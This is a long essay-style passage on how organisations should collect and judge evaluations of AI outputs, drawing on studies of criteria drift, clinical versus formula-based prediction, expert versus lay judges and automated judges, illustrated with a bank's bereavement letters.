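Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled participants' criteria, and compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep raising new questions. Their experiment can't show this, because each participant had at most 40 minutes. The participants also had no particular stake in tweets, and people judging their own kind of work may start with firmer criteria.

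### Learning or getting used to the outputs?

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for answers to three requests in their field, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease. Ten lay people who had once used a dietitian or tutor did the same, as did five language models. All wrote their first criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to the list after seeing three AI-generated answers.

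The experts gave many criteria before they saw any answers. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. After seeing the answers, the experts focused more on presentation. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but then added or revised an average of 4.2 each. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 each to 0.6.

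Szymanski and colleagues confirm that criteria drift, but ask whether the drift is partly *overfitting*, the machine learning term for when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The evaluators may have been adapting to the three answers they happened to see. For example, one answer began by saying whether the product was a good choice, and a dietitian then made that a criterion. Experts, lay people and models all tended to write criteria about features already in the answers, which made their lists more alike, so their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right.

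The fall in numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second count covers only criteria that someone added or revised. A dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions had no need to write that criterion again. Some additions were also clearly more than adaptation. When an answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion against both. She would probably have objected to them beforehand if asked.

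The experiment cannot distinguish learning from adaptation, because everyone in a field saw the same answers and nobody tested the criteria on new ones. A better test would be to show two similar groups different outputs. Criteria that both groups arrive at probably reflect what they care about, while one that only a single group arrives at may come from the examples that group saw. An evaluator with only one expert can run a similar check by trying a new criterion on outputs from another system or on work by people.

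Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, whereas the participant who wanted to look at 20 examples first preferred the opposite order. An evaluator can combine the two by writing some criteria beforehand and adding more after seeing examples. Writing criteria first helps most with noticing omissions, since a fluent answer can make a reader forget what she wanted from it, and the examples then help with whatever she could not have foreseen.

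### Twelve letters

Suppose the head of the bereavement team spends an afternoon on twelve of the bank's drafts. She first reads only the customers' messages and notes what each reply ought to do. She then puts the list away, reads the drafts and sorts them into clear accepts, clear rejects and borderline cases. She gives a brief reason for each verdict only after reaching it. Some days later she judges all twelve again.

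| Message and draft | First verdict | Reason given afterwards | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A widow asks whether the rent will still be paid. The draft offers condolences and says it will. | Accept | Kind, and answers her | Accept |
| 2. A son, writing for the third time, asks where to send the death certificate. The draft gives only the address. | Reject | No condolences | Accept |
| 3. A daughter asks how to close an account. The draft explains it after three paragraphs of sympathy. | Reject | She has to hunt for the answer | Reject |
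| 4. An executor's first message asks for a balance. The draft offers condolences and gives it. | Accept | Nothing to fix | Accept |
| 5. A widower asks whether to return the card he shops with. The draft offers condolences and says yes. | Borderline | How will he buy food? | Reject |
| 6. The daughter from letter 3, writing for the fourth time, asks for a form number. The draft offers condolences again and gives it. | Borderline | Grates, hard to say why | Reject |
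| 7. Letter 6 without the condolences. | Accept | Just what she asked for | Accept |
| 8. A son's second message says the house feels empty and asks about a direct debit. The draft answers only the question. | Reject | Ignores what he told us | Reject |
| 9. Letter 8 with a sentence about what he wrote. | Accept | Answers him properly | Accept |
| 10. The family's solicitor asks for a balance. The draft says how sorry the bank is for his loss. | Reject | It isn't his loss | Reject |
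| 11. A sister's first message asks for an appointment. The draft says "we are sorry for your loss" and offers two dates. | Borderline | That sentence again | Accept |
| 12. A nephew's first message asks who can sign a form. The draft offers condolences and tells him. | Accept | Nothing new | Accept |

Having three piles matters because the borderline letters are the most informative. A reader who must choose between yes and no will put letter 6 in one pile or the other, and the evaluator won't learn that she hesitated.

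Someone on the team made letters 7 and 9 by editing letters 6 and 8. Each pair differs only in a sentence or so, so a different verdict must come from that change or from chance, which is a reason to separate the two letters in the pile. Comparing such pairs is the most direct way to test a stated reason. Comparison also seems to suit matters of tone. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) gave 15 software and data specialists a tool for refining criteria with the help of an automated judge. The specialists preferred comparing two outputs when the criteria were subjective, and judging outputs singly when they wanted clarity and control. They also sometimes changed their own judgements while working with the tool, so the head of the team should give her verdict before she sees an automated one.

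The criterion about condolences changes. After letter 2, it would have been "every reply offers condolences". But for letters 6 and 7 she prefers the reply without condolences, and letter 8 shows that leaving them out of every later reply would also be wrong. By the end, the criterion is something like "acknowledge the loss in the first reply, and again whenever the customer brings it up", with the condition, added after letter 10, that the reader is the bereaved person. When she returns to letter 2, a reply to a third message that asks only for an address, she accepts it.

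Letter 11 shows the kind of drift to resist. Nothing is wrong with the draft. The reviewer is tired of the sentence because she has read almost the same one all afternoon, but the sister will read it only once. If the team had immediately written down "avoid stock condolences", it would have banned a good sentence because of how the evaluation was organised. The complaint would be fair if one family received that sentence in four successive letters.

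The team should keep the letters after writing the criteria and use them as courts use precedents. A judge looks for an earlier case like the new one, and either decides the same way or names a difference that justifies deciding otherwise. Similarly, a reader can compare a new draft without condolences with letters 7 and 8 to see which it resembles. If she wants to depart from both, the difference she names may be the next criterion. The team should store each letter with the customer's message, the verdict, the reason and the date, so that people can see what the decision depended on and overrule it if the bank's policy changes.

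Precedents can contain information that the criteria leave out. In the school-marking experiment, Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the syllabus and five marked answers and let it mark directly. Its marks were closer to the tutor's than those of the system that worked out explicit criteria first. This evidence is weak, because the experiment used only 37 questions and one tutor, who had made some mistakes under time pressure, and the two methods differed in more than the examples. Two automated judges rated the system with explicit criteria as better at explaining its marks.

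The second round of judging works best if the letters are in a new order and the earlier verdicts are hidden. Otherwise she may repeat a verdict just to be consistent, as one of Shankar's participants did. If she changes a verdict, the next step is to decide whether she has learned something or was only in a different mood.

The team can stop when new letters no longer produce new reasons, but twelve letters are far too few. Suppose that reasons nobody has yet mentioned would come up in a share $p$ of all letters. The chance of reading $k$ randomly chosen letters without meeting one is

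$$(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 5%, the chance of finding nothing new in twelve letters is 54%, and it takes 59 letters to bring that chance below 5%. Even 59 is a little optimistic, because a team that stops at the first run of letters with nothing new may just have been lucky. Rare and serious problems need a separate search, for example among past complaints.

### Criteria from experts' comments

An organisation may already have years of comments on drafts in which experienced staff give reasons for their judgements. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such comments into a rubric automatically in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*. A language model reads a collection of commented documents and writes a first rubric, then uses it to predict what the expert wrote about particular passages. Another step compares the predictions with the real comments, and the model revises the criteria that led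 to wrong predictions. It repeats this for ten rounds.

The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 10 on documents the model had not learned from. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after revision. For reviews of research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion was that a literature review should compare papers and not merely list them.

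Most of that improvement comes from tasks the researchers constructed. Only two of the nine tasks used comments written by people, and there the scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71. In the other seven, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the average gain was about 2.4 points. Recovering a rubric that exists is easier than finding one in the comments of a person who may never have had one. A language model also did the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues say its agreement with people needs further checking.

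The method also gives the model the passages the expert commented on, so it doesn't test whether a rubric can be used to find the passages that deserve a comment. Experts also leave few comments about missing content, because there is no text to attach them to. For the bank, such a rubric would be a good list of hypotheses to test on pairs of letters.

### Experts in a development team

In practice, experts have little time for this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks with a three-person team that was building a chatbot at an American university to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers worked as a member of the team.

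The developers drafted criteria from published advice, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts revised the draft, then checked an automated judge's scores against the chatbot's answers. Where they disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify the wording of the criteria. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the session to test new wording, so they made only small changes. Some also lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. One expert suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change, and another wanted to see the draft in advance.

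The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations against the criteria. This was too tedious because the experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a justification. The developers took over the rating because they believed the workshops had taught them roughly what the experts would say. They also adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers. Relying on the developers may have been sensible in the time available, but it meant that people without teaching expertise helped set the standard for a chatbot about teaching.

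This was one small team at one university, and others may do better. A bank could ask its experts only for a quick verdict and a few words on each letter. Someone else could then write the criteria and bring the experts pairs of letters that test those criteria.

If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, the developers also reasoned that it might not be important and tried another. This makes sense for comparing two models, because a criterion that both always meet cannot separate them. But it would be a mistake when deciding whether to send a letter, because even if every draft in a sample gives the dead man's name correctly, the bank still needs to check the next one.

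## Choosing between experts, lay people and formulas

The team behind the teaching chatbot stopped asking experts for ratings because the work took too long. An organisation should consider whether experts' judgements are worth having before it goes to much trouble to collect them. Psychologists have studied this question for most of a century, and many of their results reflect poorly on experts.

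### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies that compared two ways of predicting what people will do. Grove and Meehl later described them as a formal method, which uses an equation, a graph or a table, and an informal one, in which somebody reaches a conclusion "in the head". According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the selection was, and in all but one the formal predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better.

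One of these studies took place at the University of Minnesota in 1939. Experienced counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They interviewed each student and had the results of interest and personality tests, several other test scores, and an eight-page form the student had filled in. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The difference was not statistically significant, but the counsellors were no more accurate than the clerk despite their extra information.

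Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reports that the formula did better than the clinicians in 63 studies and worse in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

The formulas don't even have to be good. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people with several kinds of formula. The numbers below are correlations between predictions and actual outcomes.

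| Outcome | Average judge | Formula that imitates the judge | Formula with equal weights | Formula with fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
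| Later staff ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A formula with equal weights puts every cue on the same scale and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_k, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}_i}{\text{standard deviation}_i}$$

Here each $x_i$ is a cue, such as a test score, reversed if necessary so that higher is better. Dawes compares two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Suppose test scores have a mean of 650 and a standard deviation of 100, and grade averages have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant gets $1.0 - 1.0 = 0$ and the second gets $0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3$, so the second scores higher. Most people can't do this in their heads, because they don't know how much the two measures vary.

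The exact weights matter little. If two cues $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated and on the same scale, then $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still have a correlation of $4/5 = 0.80$, although each formula gives double weight to a different cue. Fitted weights are better in principle, but with few cases they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to reliably beat equal ones. A rubric with six criteria would therefore need about 100 letters with known outcomes before adjusting the weights was worthwhile.

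Surprisingly, the formula that imitates the judge did better than the judge in every row. Researchers find the weights that best reproduce a judge's own predictions, then use those weights in the judge's place. The formula probably does better because it applies the judge's policy more consistently than the judge does. A trained preference model could outperform the people it learned from for the same reason, although it would also copy any mistake they all make.

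The last row of the table is weak evidence. It covers 111 students admitted to Oregon's psychology department, but only 23 of them had usable ratings from the admissions committee, so the committee's true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The other rows use larger samples. The comparison also leaves out the applicants the committee rejected, so it doesn't measure how well the committee recognised hopeless ones.

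### People code the cues and a formula combines them

In Dawes's view, experts are still useful because people are good at knowing what to look for and at *coding* it, which means turning what they see into a rating or a category. But people are bad at combining the ratings. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated a number of features, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had coded did predict survival once a formula combined them.

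Meehl found a similar case. Skilled readers of case notes rated several fairly complex factors from each client's first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The readers' overall predictions were worthless, and the readers didn't agree with one another.

This doesn't conflict with the experiment in which Wilson and Schooler's students chose courses less well after rating every attribute. Those students still had to make the final choice themselves, whereas Dawes would have had a formula make it.

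For the bank's letters, the bereavement team could choose the criteria and rate each draft on them, and a fixed rule could add up the ratings. The research on formulas supports having the judge, whether a person or a model, rate each criterion separately and leaving the addition to a fixed rule. It is no reason to trust an automated judge that gives a single overall mark, because such a judge, although a computer program, weighs everything at once as the clinician does.

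Adding up cues works only if more of each cue is better, whatever the other cues are. Condolences don't meet this condition, because the head of the bereavement team wanted them in the first reply to a family and disliked them in the fourth. The bank can fix this by changing the criterion to "acknowledges the loss where this customer would expect it", but then whoever rates that criterion makes most of the difficult judgements.

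Adding up the criteria also lets good features make up for bad ones. That is sensible for test scores and grades, but a letter addressed to the dead man shouldn't pass because it is clear and well organised. The bank should check for such faults first and add up the criteria only for letters without them.

### Without an outcome, or without cues

In all these studies, the outcomes eventually became known, such as students' grades or whether patients survived. Without those outcomes, nobody could have shown that the formulas predicted better. Kahneman and Klein list other requirements: a set of cues that one has reason to think adequate, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the work, and conditions that are unlikely to change.

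The bank can see some outcomes, such as whether a family complained or had to write again about the same thing. It could rate 200 old letters on its criteria, have the team give the same letters an overall mark, and see which better predicts whether a family wrote again. This would be a fair comparison, and judging by past ones, the team's overall marks might well do worse. But a widow hurt by a letter may never complain, so the comparison would cover only part of what makes a letter acceptable.

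Dawes argues that equal weights are still useful when there is no outcome from which to estimate weights, as long as people know which cues matter and in which direction. His main example is a 1974 dispute in Denver. The police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, opponents said it caused far worse injuries, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The policymakers named three aims: stop a person from shooting back, avoid serious injury, and avoid harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on the aims' relative importance, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council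 accepted it.

The method made the choice of bullet follow from openly stated aims, although nobody could show that it was the right bullet, because there was no measure of rightness. It also separated factual questions about wounds, which ballistics experts are better placed to judge than policymakers, from value questions such as how much risk to bystanders a city should accept, on which those experts have no special authority. Evaluators of AI outputs often mix these two kinds of question when they ask one group of people which answer is "better overall".

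If the cues can't be coded either, a formula has nothing to add up. When the head of the team first read letter 6, for example, she could say only that it grated. The one research finding that still applies in such a case is that people who see the same case twice often judge it differently, so an evaluator who relies on a single reading by one person should expect a good deal of noise.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

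Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in judgement, while Klein, who studied the fire commanders, focused on what experts do well. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, with stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

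Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers.

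The two conditions also help explain the success of the formulas. According to Kahneman and Klein, most of the tasks in the review of 136 studies involved weak or confusing cues. The formulas were often wrong too, but they used weak cues consistently. No study found clinicians missing an obvious and reliable sign that a formula picked up. One of Dawes's comparisons, an artificial task, supports this explanation. People estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after every attempt. Their estimates correlated at 0.84 with the true values, far higher than in any of the clinical or academic tasks, although equal weights still did better, at 0.97.

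Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's statistics showed his assessments were nearly worthless, but he remained just as confident when he assessed later candidates.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions usually came true. The bank's team faces a milder risk. If it always rejects very short replies, it will never find out how families would have received them.

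### Four judges

When a change to a software project breaks something, users complain and automatic tests fail, often within days. After some years, a maintainer who reviews proposed changes should have a good sense of what breaks the project and what fits its conventions. But the reviewers whom Qi and colleagues studied had little opportunity to learn to judge speed, because hardly any of them asked for a measurement. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some parts of a job but not others *fractionated expertise*, and think it is the normal condition of professionals. They mention auditors, who may be good with unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

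It is reasonable to rely on clinicians to judge whether written health advice is correct and whether it omits a danger sign, because they know about disease and medicine is regular enough for them to learn from experience. Their predictions about what an unseen reader will do with the advice deserve less confidence. Most of their experience comes from talking to patients who could ask questions and come back, and they rarely learn what happened to someone who only read advice on a screen.

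Crowd workers, people whom a website pays small sums for short tasks, are well qualified to judge fluency in their native language, because sentences that strike native speakers as natural are natural more or less by definition. They can't judge whether a fluent sentence is true, or whether it faithfully translates a text in a language they don't read well. Careless work is also a problem, since many crowd tasks pay by the piece.

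The two conditions hardly apply to a bereaved customer reading a letter from the bank. She has had no practice or feedback, but she doesn't need them to say that the letter hurt her, because her reaction is the outcome that everyone else is trying to predict. A member of the bereavement team who says "this will upset her" is making a forecast, and a formula might make it better. However, the customer can't speak for other families, and she has no way of knowing whether the bank has given her the right deadline. The bank also can't reasonably ask people to rate drafts a week after a funeral, so customers who lost someone a year or two ago could be a good compromise.

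### Where experts and lay people differ

The best-known comparison of experts and lay people comes from machine translation. WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems, used crowd workers to score translations for some languages. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess the top systems from the 2020 competition. The translators saw whole documents and marked each error by type and severity. A fixed formula then turned the marks into a score, deducting 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Having people identify the errors and a formula combine them matches Dawes's division of labour almost exactly.

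The translators' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd's, and it placed human translations clearly above the machines. Some automatic metrics agreed with the translators more closely than the crowd did. These results concern systems from 2020, and the crowd workers and the translators used different methods, so the judges' training explains only part of the difference. Since 2024, WMT has mainly used a cheaper method in which people mark the faulty parts of a translation as minor or major errors and then give an overall score out of 100. Marking errors makes them look closely at the text, but they decide for themselves how the errors affect the overall score, whereas the 2021 method used a formula.

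In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared how experts, lay people and an automated judge evaluated health advice. They wrote 25 requests in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had two models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field, as did ten lay people per field and a judge built on GPT-4. They also tested a version of the judge that was instructed to act as an expert.

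| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the automated judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with the automated judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Without the expert instruction, the automated judge agreed with lay people 80% of the time but with experts only 60% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

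One of the experts, a psychologist, called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer that failed to warn someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. The automated judge often overlooked such problems and praised answers for being detailed, while the experts were warier of detail because too much of it can confuse or worry a patient.

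The numbers are less reliable than they look. Every figure for the automated judge is a multiple of 4%, or one request in 25, so the improvement from telling the judge to act as an expert may reflect a single request in each field. On separate questions, the instruction sometimes reduced agreement with experts. Agreement with psychologists about which answer was clearer, for example, fell from 70% to 40%. The researchers report that the difference between experts and lay people was highly significant, but 25 requests could not produce such a result on their own. The test presumably treated every person's choice as independent evidence, although the choices of ten people judging the same pair of answers are not independent.

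The study also doesn't report how often lay people agreed with experts. If the percentages for dietetics describe each group's overall verdict on the 25 requests, the judge differed from the lay people on 5 and from the experts on 9, so the two groups could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 11 to 21 requests. An evaluator who wants to know whether lay people can replace experts has to compare their verdicts directly.

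In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers. A language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into accurate and inaccurate. The participants could not reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. They found the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow the inaccurate advice. Newer models make fewer such errors, but that doesn't help lay readers recognise the ones that remain.

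### Accurate but not appropriate

Experts can miss things too, especially when they work through someone else's list of criteria. In *Texts can be accurate but still not appropriate*, Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, describes an answer from Med-PaLM, an early medical model from Google, to a question about how to tell whether ear pain is serious. The answer lists infections and earwax, then brain tumours and strokes as more serious possible causes. Google's researchers had asked a panel of clinicians to rate the model's answers on 12 criteria, and Reiter was impressed by how thorough this was.

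Then he showed some of the answers to a family doctor he knew. She said she would never use them, because mentioning brain tumours would frighten her patients, and in the great majority of cases the fear would be unwarranted. She thought it would be enough to tell patients to see a doctor if the pain continued or got worse.

Only one of the 12 criteria was relevant, and it covered inappropriate and incorrect content together. Med-PaLM did worse on it than on any other criterion, so the panel may have disliked some answers for the doctor's reason. But a combined score can't show whether a clinician objected to a false statement or a true but frightening one, and the published evaluation did not mention this problem. Two separate criteria would have helped, as would a space for comments. One doctor's opinion also isn't decisive, because another might prefer to mention rare causes so that nobody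 ignores them.

Patients could settle part of this disagreement, because they know better than any doctor whether the answer frightened them. But they don't know whether the fear is justified, which depends on how often ear pain turns out to be a tumour and on what happens to people who wait. An evaluator would need to ask patients about the fear and doctors about the risk, much as Hammond and Adelman asked some people about aims and others about bullets.

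Reiter had usually assumed that a text was acceptable in content if it contained nothing false and left out nothing important. He now adds that accurate statements can mislead. When he wrote this, Tesla's shares had quadrupled in three years but had lost two thirds of their value in the past year. A report containing only the first fact would have been true but misleading.

### Which human judgements an automated judge can replace

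In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Reiter argues that one evaluation is better than another if it better predicts how good the texts will be in real use, a standard similar to Meehl's. By this standard, he thinks automated judges can replace most ratings by crowd workers and students, who are seldom typical of the people who will use the system. But he thinks ratings by experts or representative users are still worth having for subtler qualities such as trust and safety. In one project, experts rated the safety of a model's replies to people struggling with a diet, and his group could not get language models to reproduce those ratings reliably.

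He expects automated judges to replace expert *annotation* only in part. In annotation, experts read a text closely and mark each problem, as the translators did. A model can take over some of this work once people understand very well which problems to look for, which they learn by having experts annotate first. He cites a study in which legal experts found many errors in model-written legal texts, and doubts that a model would have found them.

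This is an experienced researcher's opinion, supported by examples but not by a systematic comparison. It dates from when GPT-4 was the usual automated judge, so the share of annotation that models can do has probably grown. The figures from Szymanski and colleagues fit his view of crowd ratings, since little is lost by replacing lay people with a cheaper automated judge that agrees with them 80% of the time. But if lay people were the wrong judges, their replacement will be too.

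### When lay judgement is the right standard

Lay people are the right judges when what matters is their own response to a text: whether they understand it, are offended by it, trust it, and got what they wanted. They should be the text's intended readers, or people as similar to them as possible. The bank's staff have read thousands of letters about probate (the legal process of settling a dead person's affairs) and can no longer tell which words are confusing. A 24-year-old crowd worker who has never lost anyone may be no better at predicting how an 80-year-old widow will take the letter.

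It is better to test some of these responses than to ask readers about them. People who say that a letter is clear may still have misunderstood it, so the bank should ask them what they would do next and by when. Readers can report that they trust an answer, but the medical study showed that they may trust it when they shouldn't. A high trust rating therefore counts in an answer's favour only if someone with the relevant knowledge has checked the content.

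Lay judgement is the wrong standard for errors that a reader can't see. A letter that gives the wrong deadline reads like one that gives the right one, and the family will find out only after the deadline has passed. To check the date, the bank needs someone who knows its rules or a program that can look it up. A widow also won't notice if the letter fails to mention a fee she could have avoided.

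Harm that takes a long time to appear is harder to judge, because experts may not see it either. The little feedback they get on it comes late, so they do not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Readers may also like a text that does them no good. Reiter helped to evaluate a system that produced texts to help people stop smoking. The researchers ran a randomised trial and found that the system was not effective. Smokers and doctors could not have established this by reading the texts.

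## Collecting judgements and reading disagreement

Once an organisation has chosen its judges, it has to decide what to ask them, what to hide from them and how many should read each output. These choices influence the verdicts and determine how much anyone can learn when two judges disagree.

### Accept, rate or compare

The simplest format asks whether an output is acceptable. The bank has to make the same decision about each letter, and answering takes little time. But a letter with one clumsy phrase gets the same verdict as a letter that would hurt a widow. Partly for this reason, METR's maintainers rejected human-written fixes they considered nearly finished. Adding a third answer, like the "borderline" pile for the twelve letters, recovers some of the lost information.

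A scale records degrees, but people use the numbers differently. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an audit of New York City's health department, which sent about 160 inspectors to restaurants at random. Over many visits, each inspector should have seen a similar mix. Yet some inspectors averaged 15 violation points and others as many as 50, when 28 points was then a fail.

Describing what the numbers mean should reduce such differences. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had people rate a model's one-sentence interpretations of what teachers and their interviewers had said. In the rating guide, a 1 or 2 for accuracy meant that the sentence distorted the speaker's meaning or captured only part of it, but a 3 meant only "a mid-level interpretation". Middle scores are often hard to interpret, because a judge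 may give one when an output is mediocre, when it has one great strength and one great fault, or when she can't decide.

An evaluator can also correct for strict and lenient judges afterwards. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes how Seattle and the surrounding King County pooled several inspections of each restaurant and adjusted the scores within each inspector's area. But if the restaurants in one area really are dirtier, this adjustment hides the difference. The bank can avoid this problem by assigning letters to its judges at random, rather than giving one judge all the letters to solicitors.

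Comparing two outputs avoids the problem of severity, since a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which letter is better. Comparison also picks up small differences. However, as in GDPval, the preferred output may still be unacceptable. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, with 100 letters making 4,950 pairs. Comparison works best for choosing between two systems that have answered the same 100 customers, because then there are only 100 pairs to read.

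### One verdict or several

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, scored AI-generated explanations of software failures by counting how many of six yes-or-no criteria each one met. The criteria ask whether an explanation identifies the right problem, traces how it caused the failure, proposes a usable next step, refers to the material provided, is readable, and is brief. Programmed checks decide some of the criteria. For example, an explanation counts as referring to the material if it mentions at least two specific lines or functions.

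The total was informative, since AI systems repaired the software more often when they had a high-scoring explanation, and low-scoring explanations could be worse than none. But the total gives brevity as much weight as finding the right problem so, as is common with totals, good features can make up for bad ones.

Separate verdicts also help to locate a disagreement. Two readers may disagree overall about a bank letter, but both say that it answers the question and differ only on whether it acknowledges the loss, so the team knows what to discuss. Readers should still give their overall verdict first, because rating many attributes can distort it, as it did for Wilson and Schooler's students.

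### What to hide from the judges

Judges should not know who or what produced an output, because the author's reputation can sway them, as the study by Qi and colleagues suggests. But they do need the context in which it was produced. Han and colleagues gave their raters the full interview transcript, and someone judging a bank letter needs the customer's message and any earlier correspondence.

Each judge should also record a verdict before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise two matching verdicts may be one person's opinion counted twice.

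It can also help to hide a verdict's consequences from the person giving it. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that King County's restaurant inspectors cited fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness, after the county began to display ratings to the public. Separate observers, who gave the restaurants no report, found no matching improvement in how the restaurants handled food. The inspectors had apparently become more lenient once a citation could affect the displayed rating. A member of the bereavement team may feel similar pressure if rejecting a draft means that a colleague has to stay late to rewrite it. The bank could collect some of its verdicts on last month's letters, where a rejection no longer has consequences.

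### Time, fatigue and known cases

How long a judge needs depends on the fault. In an article that Stanford Law School republished, Ho and Elias describe Ray Solis, a food inspector who asks deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. An inspector who took only a quick look would have missed the dirt, and a judge who reads a bank letter quickly can just as easily miss a wrong deadline. For tone, the family's first reaction matters, and a judge who studies every sentence for ten minutes may lose sight of it. The bank could therefore ask for a quick verdict on tone and have someone check the facts separately.

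Long sessions can also make judges more lenient. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes a Harvard Business School working paper, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), which analysed thousands of inspection records. Inspectors became more lenient as the day went on, and the paper estimates that they would cite 9.9% more violations without such schedule effects. An evaluator can keep sessions short and give each judge the outputs in a different random order, so that judges don't read all of one system's letters when they are tired.

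Mixing in letters of known quality, as METR did with merged fixes, also shows whether judges are paying attention. A judge who accepts a letter addressed to the dead man, for example, probably isn't reading the letters. The evaluator can also check for drift by putting comparable known letters near the beginning and the end, but this takes many letters. Suppose a judge accepts 16 of 20 known letters in the morning and 12 of 20 in the afternoon. A gap at least that large would appear by chance more than one time in five, so the evaluator would have to combine results from several days or several judges.

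Letters that test judges' attention must have an obvious right answer. If an evaluator uses borderline letters and dismisses everyone who gives the "wrong" answer, the remaining judges will be those who share the evaluator's taste.

### How many judges should read each output

If the bank can pay for 300 readings, it can have 300 letters read once or 100 letters read three times. To estimate how often a typical reader would accept the system's letters, it should choose 300 letters and divide them among several judges, because a new letter adds more information than another reading of an old one. To decide whether a particular letter is acceptable, or to build reference labels, it needs more than one reading per letter.

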